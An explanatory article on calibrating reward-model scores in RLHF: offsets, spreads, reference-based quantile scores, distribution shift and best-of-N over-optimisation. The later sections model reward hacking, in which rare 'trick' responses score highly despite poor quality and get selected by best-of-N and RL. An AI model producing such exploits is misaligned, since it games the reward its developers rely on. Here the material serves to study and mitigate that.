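# Calibrating reward-model scores against samples from a reference policy

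## Reward models, policies and two meanings of calibration

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgement, which nobody can collect for every answer a model writes during training. Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating each one with the reward model. Lambert cautions that the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective".

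Researchers call the language model a policy because for each prompt x it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y. The reward model is a function r(x, y) that maps a prompt and a response to one number. This number is the raw score, before any correction.

### From preference pairs to scores

People find it hard to put a consistent number on an answer and easier to pick the better of two, so most reward models learn from pairs. The link between picks and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

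P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Here it turns the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. This probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. The gap is the logarithm of the odds of that preference.

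Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the labels. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores 2 lower, in which case the update raises its score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores for the same prompt.

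OpenAI's researchers worked this way for the InstructGPT models, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs a prompt. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model that was nearly certain about every pair would be overconfident, however well it had learned the task. (Process reward models, which score the separate steps of a solution, are a different design from the whole-response models described here.)

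### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N responses from a policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of outputs without changing the policy's weights. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. If no two responses tie, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response by N·qᴺ⁻¹, where q is the share of the policy's own responses that it outscores. With N = 4, a response that outscores 90% of the others becomes about 2.9 times as likely as before, and one that outscores 50% becomes half as likely.

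Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. Left alone, it would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The training objective is to maximise, over policies π,

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

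E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses; it is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of parting. Rafailov and colleagues set out the exact solution, which earlier work had derived:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

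where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. So the best policy under this objective is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score. Suppose the reference policy writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and B scores 2 points higher. With β = 1 the solution writes B 45% of the time. With β = 0.5 it writes B 86% of the time. If the two-point lead was an error of the reward model, the policy moves towards the error by exactly as much.

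Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute, so developers approximate the solution with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety in the responses. The InstructGPT team applied the penalty at every token (the word or word-piece that a language model emits at one step) to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model.

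The remaining use is filtering data, where a developer has a large pool of responses to many prompts and wants to keep the best ones for training. In one test in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), the pool held four responses to each of 378 prompts, and the filter kept the 454 highest-scoring responses, 30% of the pool, regardless of which prompt they answered.

Filtering, unlike the other two uses, depends on across-prompt comparisons, which Bradley-Terry training never makes. Best-of-N needs only a within-prompt ranking, the order of several responses to one prompt. The exact solution above also needs the gaps between scores within a prompt, but adding 5 points to the score of every response to that prompt changes nothing, because Z(x) absorbs the shift. In filtering, those 5 points could put all four responses to that prompt into the training set.

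### Whose responses

Such a system involves at least four distributions of responses, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

The policies that generate the training responses determine what kinds of responses the reward model learns from. In the textbook recipe, all the responses come from a single model produced by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The responses compared for InstructGPT came mostly from supervised fine-tuned models, with some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. A developer who downloads a public preference dataset gets responses from whichever models its makers used.

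The reference policy anchors the penalty in reinforcement learning. In the corrections discussed here, it also supplies the sample responses used to restate a raw score. It may not be the model that generated the training responses. When Rafailov and colleagues could not get the model that had generated their preference pairs, they trained a substitute on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski drew their reference samples from two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the samples were two to three times as long as the responses being scored. They count decoding settings, such as the sampling temperature, as part of the reference policy. This seems right, because changing the temperature changes the samples, and so the basis for comparison, even when the weights stay the same.

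The policy in training starts out equal to the reference policy and moves away from it with every update. By the end of training, the reward model is scoring text that the reference policy, or whoever wrote the training responses, would rarely have produced. Selection can cause a similar shift without any training. Best-of-N sampling and filtering keep the highest-scoring responses, which may score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

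A reward model faces a distribution shift when the prompts or responses it scores come from a different distribution than those it was trained on. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call this a prompt shift when the prompts differ in distribution, and a response shift when only the responses do. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers throughout. To test response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses. Changing the sampler while keeping the prompts causes only a response shift, and reinforcement learning on new prompts causes both.

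Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) listed distributional shift among the main obstacles to reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written when most learned reward functions were for games and simulated robots. They argued that a reward model has to be accurate on behaviour the agent has not yet tried, so that it can guide the agent towards good behaviour and away from bad. They thought the problem was worse for the reward model than for the policy, since fine-tuning can sometimes repair a broken policy if the reward model is intact. They knew of no principled solution. Their partial remedy was to keep collecting human feedback while the agent trains, because agents in early experiments had learned to exploit frozen reward models. Unlike that remedy, reference samples require no new human labels.

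### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" has two meanings in work on reward models, and papers rarely stop to say which one they intend.

Outcome calibration is the older meaning and comes from the study of classifiers. A predicted probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of the outcome. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. For a reward model, the outcome might be that an answer is correct or that a person prefers it to another, and checking calibration against either outcome requires labels.

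Reference-based calibration restates a raw score relative to the scores of reference-policy responses to the same prompt, without using labels of true quality. One version is the centred score, which subtracts the mean reference score. Another is the quantile score, which is the share of reference responses that a response outscores, with ties counting half. Balashankar and colleagues call the quantile score the "calibrated reward".

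They also report that reward models are "typically miscalibrated" in this sense. They scored 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts from a dataset of helpfulness dialogues and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the plot was far from the straight line that perfect calibration would give. This shows how unevenly scores spread and how much the spread varies between prompts, but it isn't evidence that the model misjudges quality. A Bradley-Terry score can be any real number, and nothing in the loss spaces the scores evenly, so almost any reward model would fail this test.

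A scorer can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Suppose the reference policy answers an easy arithmetic question correctly nine times in ten, and one scorer gives every response 0.9. Its outcome calibration is perfect, since 90% of the responses with that score are correct. But all the responses tie, so each has a quantile score of 0.5, and 0.9 misstates where they fall among the reference samples. A second scorer ranks responses by length alone and gives each one the share of reference responses that are shorter. It passes the reference-based test by construction. If length is unrelated to correctness on this question, a response of median length scores 0.5 but still has a 90% chance of being correct, so the score would be badly misleading if read as a probability of success.

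Balashankar and colleagues show that, when the reward model is the judge, the average quantile score of a policy's responses equals its win rate over the reference policy, which is how often its response beats a reference response to the same prompt. If people agreed with every one of the reward model's comparisons, the two meanings of calibration would coincide, because a response's quantile score would also accurately predict how often people prefer it to a reference sample. Measuring how often people do agree requires labelled data.

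### Measuring outcome calibration

The common measure of outcome calibration is expected calibration error. It groups predictions into M bins of similar confidence and, in each bin, compares the average confidence with the share of predictions that came true. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Guo and colleagues apply this to a classifier's confidence in the class it picks, but the same arithmetic works for a predicted probability of success. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) lists the Brier score as an alternative. It needs no bins. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better for both measures.

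Suppose two scorers predict whether each of four responses is correct, and three of the four are.

| Response | Outcome | Scorer A | Squared error | Scorer B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | correct | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | correct | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |

Scorer A's scores fall into two bins. In the 0.9 bin both responses are correct, a gap of 0.1, and in the 0.2 bin one of two is correct, a gap of 0.3. Its expected calibration error is therefore 0.2, and its Brier score is 0.70 / 4 = 0.175. Scorer B's scores fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its expected calibration error is zero. Its Brier score is 0.1875, slightly worse than A's. Scorer B gives every response the same score, so it can't separate correct responses from incorrect ones,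 and expected calibration error alone doesn't detect this.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, applied the measure to reward models. They treat the two responses in a pair as two classes and take the larger Bradley-Terry probability as the confidence. To create distribution shifts, they machine-translated English prompts, English summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. On the original English, the reward model picked the preferred summary 72.3% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 14.5%. Translating only the summaries cut accuracy to 65.7% and raised the error to 20.0%. Translating only the prompts cut accuracy to 70.3% but lowered the error to 10.8%. The study tested one small reward model from 2023 on an artificial shift, so the sizes of these changes may not be typical.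 Even so, the prompt result shows that a reward model can get worse at choosing between responses while its calibration error improves.

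## What a raw reward score does and does not say

A reward model's score of 4 doesn't show on its own whether a response is good, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fully determine the scale of the scores for a given prompt. It leaves the offset, the level around which those scores sit, completely free. It does constrain the spread, how far apart the scores lie, but often badly. Both problems exist even when the same model writes all the responses.

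### Why the offset is free

Take any reward model r and any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and define a second reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y_w) − r′(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) + c(x) − r(x, y_l) − c(x) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every pair. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, say +100 for a question about cooking and −7 for one about Python. Adding 100 turns scores of 3 and 1 into 103 and 101, which predict the same preference. Collecting more pairs doesn't determine the constant, since c(x) cancels in each new pair too. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the model "underdetermined" for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls a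 reward model "not an absolute measurement device".

A trained reward model still outputs a definite number, with an offset that the preference data don't determine. The offset comes from the network's architecture, its starting weights and any regularisation (extra terms in the loss that favour some solutions over others). Because all prompts share the same weights, an update that widens the gap between two responses' scores on one prompt also moves the scores on others.

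Eisenstein and colleagues set a zero point for every prompt by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))². Scores of 6 and 4 sum to 10, so their penalty is proportional to 100, while scores of 1 and −1 have the same gap but no penalty. The penalty therefore pulls the midpoint of each training pair's scores towards zero. This zero point is only a convention, because the penalty has the same effect whether both responses are excellent or both are dreadful.

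Ratings of single responses do determine the offset of a reward model's scores. If a rater gives a response 3 out of 4 and the model is trained with squared error to predict that rating, adding 5 to a correct prediction raises the loss from 0 to 25. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such ratings can be combined without adjustment.

### What the gaps mean

The gap between two scores is meaningful, unlike the offset. If 73% of people prefer response A to response B, the average loss is lowest, at 0.58, when A scores 1 point higher. At a gap of 2, the loss rises to 0.67 because the gap overstates the share of people who prefer A.

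This works only if enough people judge the same pair, or similar pairs, and their labels reflect the true rate of disagreement. When a pair has one label, or several that all agree, no finite gap minimises the loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.007 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Each training step on that pair widens the gap slightly, so its final size depends on when training stops, how strong the regularisation is, and how many similar pairs have the opposite label. A large network can also memorise the labels, turning one person's near-arbitrary choice between two similar answers into a wide gap. One theoretical analysis, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), clips score differences to a fixed range, which prevents unbounded gaps.

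Missing comparisons cause a related problem. Suppose labellers see four responses to one prompt and compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 3 points to the scores of both A and B then leaves the loss unchanged. The gap between A and C, like the offset, depends on how the network generalises from other comparisons.

Even a perfectly fitted score gap measures how widely people agree that one response is better, not how much better it is. Correcting a spelling mistake in an otherwise identical answer might win 99% of comparisons, a gap of 4.6. Replacing a terse answer with a thorough one might win only 60%, a gap of 0.4, even if that change matters far more to the people who wanted it.

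### Which uses each problem harms

| Use of the scores | Arbitrary offset | Distorted spread |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N on one prompt | No effect | No effect |
| KL-regularised training | Cancels | Changes how far the policy moves |
| Fixed threshold or pooled filtering | Changes which prompts' responses pass | Changes how many responses per prompt pass |
| Average score, two policies on the same prompts | Cancels in the comparison | Gives some prompts more weight |
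| Average score, different prompts | Shifts the average | Gives some prompts more weight |
| Sum of several reward models, on one prompt | Cancels | Gives some reward models more weight |
| Minimum or median of several reward models | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking |

Neither problem affects best-of-N, because adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which response scores highest. Overfitting does hurt best-of-N if it changes the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

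In KL-regularised training the offset cancels, as Zhang, Zuo and colleagues also prove in *DDO-RM* (2026) for a finite set of candidate responses. The gaps between scores still affect the policy, because the exact solution multiplies two responses' odds under the reference policy by exp(gap / β). If β = 1 and the reference policy writes two responses equally often, a gap of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring one. A gap of 5 gives odds of 148 to 1, so the trained policy almost never writes the other response. Yet both gaps could come from pairs with only one label each, and such data don't support either size over the other.

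Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β. A developer can therefore correct a spread that is too wide everywhere by raising β, but no single β suits a spread that varies from prompt to prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the limiting case: without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. A gap that keeps growing has the same effect at any fixed β. (Actual training estimates its updates from a limited number of samples, so a large offset can add noise unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline.)

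A fixed threshold offers no such protection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that, for five of six reward models, a raw-score threshold that kept 30% of one set of responses kept 46% to 60% of another, although the second set came from a different source and may have contained better responses. Filtering a pool to a fixed size avoids this change in the total, but the spread of each prompt's scores still affects which responses are kept. Suppose the four responses to one prompt score −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the four to another score −6, −2, 2 and 6. Both prompts average zero. A filter that keeps the top two of the eight takes both from the second prompt, even though its scores are just the first prompt's multiplied by four.

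When the same reward model scores two policies on the same prompts, each prompt's offset cancels in the difference between the average scores. Differences in spread between prompts remain, so one prompt can outweigh many others. For example, if policy A scores 0.5 higher than policy B on nine prompts and 10 lower on the tenth, B's average is 0.55 higher. If the policies are scored on different prompts, a higher average may reflect only higher offsets.

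### Combining several reward models

Developers sometimes combine reward models in the hope that one will make up for another's mistakes. How much the offsets matter then depends on how developers combine the scores. Suppose model A gives two responses scores of 5 and 3, while model B gives them −1 and 2. A cautious developer might use the lower score for each response, −1 and 2, which favours the second response. Now add 10 to both of model B's scores, which doesn't change the model's training loss. The lower scores become 5 and 3, which favours the first response. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced their penalty to prevent this, because they wanted to use the median and minimum across reward models.

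The sum is safer for comparing responses to one prompt. It favours the second response both before and after the shift, by 5 to 4 and by 15 to 14. But if model A's original scores are doubled and model B's are left at their original values, the sums become 9 and 8 and the first response wins. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the same distinction for averages of several judges. An offset that is constant across a prompt's responses changes the absolute score but cancels when selecting among them. They put each judge on a common scale before averaging, by subtracting one constant and dividing by another, both fitted on separate data. This corrects a judge that is generally generous, but not one that is generous only on certain prompts. Those differences between prompts could still affect whether an average passes a threshold.

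### Whether offsets carry information anyway

The derivation proves that the loss permits arbitrary offsets, but not that trained reward models have them. A network learns from many thousands of prompts at once, and a single scale for all of them may be easier to learn. On such a scale, responses to a prompt that models usually answer badly would all get low scores, so discarding the offset would discard useful information.

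*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for a shared scale. The researchers took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, and sampled 32 responses to each from five language models. Three small reward models, all trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, scored the responses. The researchers then tried to predict each prompt's average score from the prompt alone, using a linear model on a numerical representation of its text. This would largely fail if the offsets were arbitrary noise. For one reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance on unseen prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses. Differences between the four categories accounted for some of this, but the predictions still explained 19% to 50% of the variance within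 categories.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts, with few responses to each, pushes a network towards a single scale, or that refusals get low scores whatever the prompt. Predictability is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because an offset that depended only on topic or prompt length would be predictable without carrying any information about quality. They also used the predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected score, which beat using the model with the best average score in the prompt's category. But that choice compares models on the same prompt, where the offset cancels, so its success can't show that the offsets are meaningful.

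Human ratings provide a more direct test, and they suggest that the offsets hold real information about some prompts, mixed with variation that human ratings don't share. On one dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found correlations of 0.22 to 0.31 between a prompt's mean reward score and its mean human rating, even when the two means came from different responses. Human ratings of the two sets of responses correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models reached a good part of the correlation one could expect. On a second dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in reward scores but almost none of the variance in human ratings.

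The scores of LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade answers, contain similar information. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 and compared its grades with reference scores supplied with the data. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% in the reference scores. The correlation between the grades and the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompt averages, so the judge was better at telling which prompts had good answers than which answer to a prompt was best.

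Such a judge is therefore more useful for filtering than its within-prompt ranking suggests, but its overall correlation overstates its usefulness for best-of-N. Choosing the judge's top response captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. This was partly because the judge used only about 20 distinct grades and gave both responses the same grade in two-thirds of pairs. In a separate test on pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which response was better raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%, though some deliberately easy pairs inflated both figures.

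### Putting different prompts on one scale

Direct comparisons rank responses to the same prompt more finely than absolute grades do, but absolute grades put responses to different prompts on a common scale. Some recent methods aim for both by adding information that comparisons within a prompt can't supply.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 individual responses from real conversations instead of on pairs. A language model had sorted the responses into four levels of satisfaction by reading the users' next messages. The reward model predicts the probabilities that satisfaction exceeds levels 1, 2 and 3, and the score is 1 plus their sum, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. Every score lies between 1 and 4 and refers to the same levels whatever the prompt. Peng and colleagues report that the score predicts users' positive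 or negative reactions across conversations better than conventional reward models do. However, the scale measures satisfaction, and users who ask certain kinds of questions may be harder to please. Some users also complained when a model rightly refused a request, and the researchers had to filter out labels of that kind.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, keep the comparisons and estimate the offset and spread separately. They work on search, where a judge assesses the relevance of documents to a query, so that the query takes the place of the prompt and the documents that of the responses. An LLM judge first compares the documents for each query in groups of ten, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into a score θ for each document. As with reward models, these scores have no common zero across queries. The judge then answers five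 yes-or-no questions about every document, from whether its topic relates to the query to whether it treats the topic in depth. A statistical model from educational testing, where it puts test-takers on one scale through shared questions, connects the two:

P(document passes criterion c) = σ(γ_c · (τ_q · θ + α_q − β_c)).

Here β_c is the difficulty of the criterion and γ_c measures how sharply the criterion separates documents. Both are the same for every query, while the offset α_q and the positive stretch τ_q are specific to each query. If almost every document for a query fails even the easiest criterion, the query's fitted α_q is low. The comparisons alone would show only which of those poor documents was best. Because τ_q is positive, the correction never changes the order of documents within a query.

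The stretch fitted to each query's scores ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of queries on one benchmark collection. The same gap in Bradley-Terry scores could therefore represent a difference in relevance three times as large on one query as on another, and subtracting a constant from each query's scores would not have corrected this. The expected calibration error fell from 0.371 for a sigmoid of the raw scores to 0.017 after calibration. Both errors were measured against the judge's answers, to which the model had been fitted, so agreement with people is better evidence. Schmidt and colleagues had 46 outside annotators grade documents without seeing the scores. After calibration, the correlation between a query's mean score and its mean human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795.

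The improvement depends on the judge answering the absolute questions well and on the questions suiting the task. Five criteria may capture the relevance of a search result more easily than the quality of an open-ended answer. A developer would have to write and test a different set for open-ended answers.

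## Why scores become unreliable on another model's responses

An arbitrary offset or a distorted spread still leaves the responses to one prompt in the right order. Scoring another model's responses can put them in the wrong order too, and then even best-of-N picks the wrong response. Features that correlated with quality in the training responses may not do so in the new model's. A reward model that can't represent quality exactly is also least accurate on the kinds of response that were rare in its training data. Selecting responses by score adds to the error because it favours those the reward model overrates.

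### Features that stop tracking quality

A reward model learns the features that distinguish the preferred responses in its training pairs from the rejected ones. Some of these features make a response good, while others only accompany good responses from a particular model. Suppose one model's longer answers cover more of the question, so labellers prefer the longer of two answers 80% of the time. A reward model that scored length alone would be 80% accurate on that model's responses. Another model might write longer answers by repeating itself. If labellers prefer the longer of its answers only 40% of the time, the same reward model does worse than chance on them, even though the prompts and the labellers' taste are the same.

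The training responses also determine which mistakes a reward model learns to penalise. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, answered a question about a girl with eye pain, chills and double vision. Two of its answers identified the likely cause as a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and called it an emergency, but only one mentioned urgent imaging. Comparing these answers can teach a reward model about imaging but not about wrong diagnoses. A weaker model probably gets the diagnosis wrong more often, and a reward model trained only on pairs like this one would have little basis for penalising that error.

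### Errors where training data were sparse

A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its weights reproduces true quality for every response. Training then finds the best average fit to the training pairs, which is usually close for common kinds of response and poor for rare ones.

Suppose quality depends only on length and equals 6L − L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. Quality is 5 at 100 words, peaks at 9 at 300 words and is back to 5 at 500. The reward model can only represent a straight line, and its training responses are all between 100 and 200 words long. The line 2 + 3L matches true quality at both ends of that range and is never off by more than 0.25 in between. At 500 words, however, it gives a score of 17 when the true quality is 5, so the reward model ranks a 500-word response far above the ideal 300-word one, which scores 11. If the training responses were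 400 to 500 words long, the fitted line would slope downwards and the reward model would always score the shorter response higher.

A large neural network can represent curves, so it doesn't have this limitation. But if no training response is longer than 200 words, the training loss is the same whether the fitted curve turns down at 300 words or keeps rising. Developers can use importance weighting to give more weight to training pairs that resemble the new model's responses, but only if the data contain such pairs.

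### Selection favours overrated responses

Errors that average out over all responses don't average out over the selected ones. Suppose the true quality of a model's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The developer uses best-of-N with N = 100.

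The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the selected score averages 2.51 · √(1 + s²). On average, a fraction 1 / (1 + s²) of the selected score reflects true quality, and the rest is error. The selected response's true quality therefore averages 2.51 / √(1 + s²).

| Error s.d. | Random pairs in the right order | Selected score | True quality of selected response |
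|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 2.81 | 2.25 |
| 1.0 | 75% | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Suppose a developer switches to another model whose responses are just as good, but the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.5. The selected response's score rises from 2.81 to 3.55 while its true quality falls from 2.25 to 1.77, so a developer who looked only at scores would think the new model was better.

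Best-of-100 is far better than a random response in both cases, and with errors like these, drawing more responses always helps. At N = 1,000, true quality averages 2.90 with the smaller errors and 2.29 with the larger ones. But more draws can do harm if a few responses have very large errors. Suppose that, for the reward model with an error standard deviation of 0.5, 1% of the responses contain a trick that earns a score of 6, although their true quality is −1. Ordinary responses almost never score that high, so a trick response gets the highest score whenever the sample contains one.

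| N | Chance that a trick response wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

Ordinary accuracy tests would barely detect the trick, because it lowers the share of random pairs ranked correctly only from 85% to 84%. Reinforcement learning also exploits it. With β = 1, the policy that exactly maximises the KL-regularised objective produces trick responses 69% of the time, up from 1%.

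Zhang and colleagues show that errors on high-scoring responses cause most of the harm in KL-regularised training too. They measure a response's true quality by the share of reference responses that it beats, and suppose that the reward model outputs the same range of values but assigns some to the wrong responses. Under their formula with β = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of the reference policy's responses makes up 63% of the trained policy's output, and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. A perfect reward model gives the trained policy a 90% win rate over the reference policy. Reversing the order of the worse half of the responses leaves the win rate at about 90%, but reversing the better half cuts it to 60%.

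The KL divergence from the reference policy is the same in all three cases, so monitoring it wouldn't reveal the problem. The analysis assumes that equally good responses get equal scores, which excludes reward models that overrate some responses for their length or style.

### Coverage and the limits of best-of-N

Best-of-N can only return responses that the policy actually writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much this matters when the reward model is imperfect. They compare the selected response with the responses of some better policy π*, and define its coverage by the reference policy as

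C = the average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses y from π*.

If π* picks at random from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, it produces each of them 100 times as often as the reference policy does, so C = 100. A higher C means the reference policy covers the good responses less well.

Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error by ε², its average squared error on the reference policy's responses. This average can be small even when the errors on a few responses are large. If ε² is 0.0025 and all of the error falls on the best 1% of responses, the reward model is wrong about each of those by 0.5, because 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. They prove that for any selection method, there is some case in which the true reward falls short of that of π* by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²), no matter how many responses the method draws. In this example, that shortfall is 0.125.

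The same calculation applies when a new model writes the responses, with the models that wrote the training responses as π_ref and the new model as π*. The average size of the reward model's error on the new model's responses can be as large as √(C · ε²). If the new model writes responses that the training models never would, C is infinite, and accuracy on the training responses puts no limit on the error on the new ones.

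For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues limit the shortfall by the sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

R · C / N + √(N · ε²),

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response as good as those of π*. The second term grows with N, because a larger sample is also more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates. Even at the best N, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for all methods is proportional to ε. Making ε eight times smaller would therefore make best-of-N's worst case only four times smaller.

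Huang and colleagues propose a different method that does reach the general limit. It never selects responses that score below a threshold, and selects the others with probability proportional to how far their scores exceed it. They tested this method and best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N increased, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, even though the selected responses had high scores, while the accuracy of their method didn't fall.

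Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that measuring a reward model's error as squared error makes best-of-N look worse than it is. Doubling every score, for example, changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N returns. They instead measure how often the reward model and true quality disagree about which of two reference responses is better, and judge the selected response by its win rate over the reference policy. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor.

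One step of their proof bounds the error in terms of N. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so pairs that the reward model misorders become at most N times as common. If the reward model misorders 2% of pairs of reference responses, best-of-4's true win rate is at most 8 percentage points below the win rate computed from the reward model's scores. At N = 50 the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, and actual results can be much better. In the normal-error example above, the reward model with the larger errors misorders 25% of pairs, so the bound already reaches 100 points at N = 4, but best-of-100 still picks much better responses than a random choice would.

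The two papers reach different conclusions about best-of-N because they count rare, large failures differently. A very harmful response can greatly lower the average true reward, but it counts as only one loss in a win rate. Win rate seems a reasonable measure for ordinary chat, where users compare acceptable answers. Average reward is safer when one terrible answer can outweigh many good ones.

The papers agree that best-of-N over-optimises when N is too large. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block draw N responses and return a random one from the top N / M, where the developer chooses M. In the example with the trick, a developer could draw 1,000 responses and pick one at random from the top 100. Only about ten of those would be trick responses, so true quality would average about 1.35, compared with −1 for best-of-1,000. The developer still has to choose M without knowing how common such responses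 are.

### Early evidence from altered text

In the 2023 translation test by LeVine and colleagues, described earlier, translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. Translating both lowered accuracy only a little further, to 64.4%, and the expected calibration error was about the same as when only the summaries were translated.

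They also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. Another model's fluent answers are probably more like the lightly altered text than the scrambled text, so overconfidence is probably worst on them. Neither translation nor random editing reproduces another model's habits, so the experiment separates the effect of changing responses from the effect of changing prompts, but doesn't test responses written by another model.

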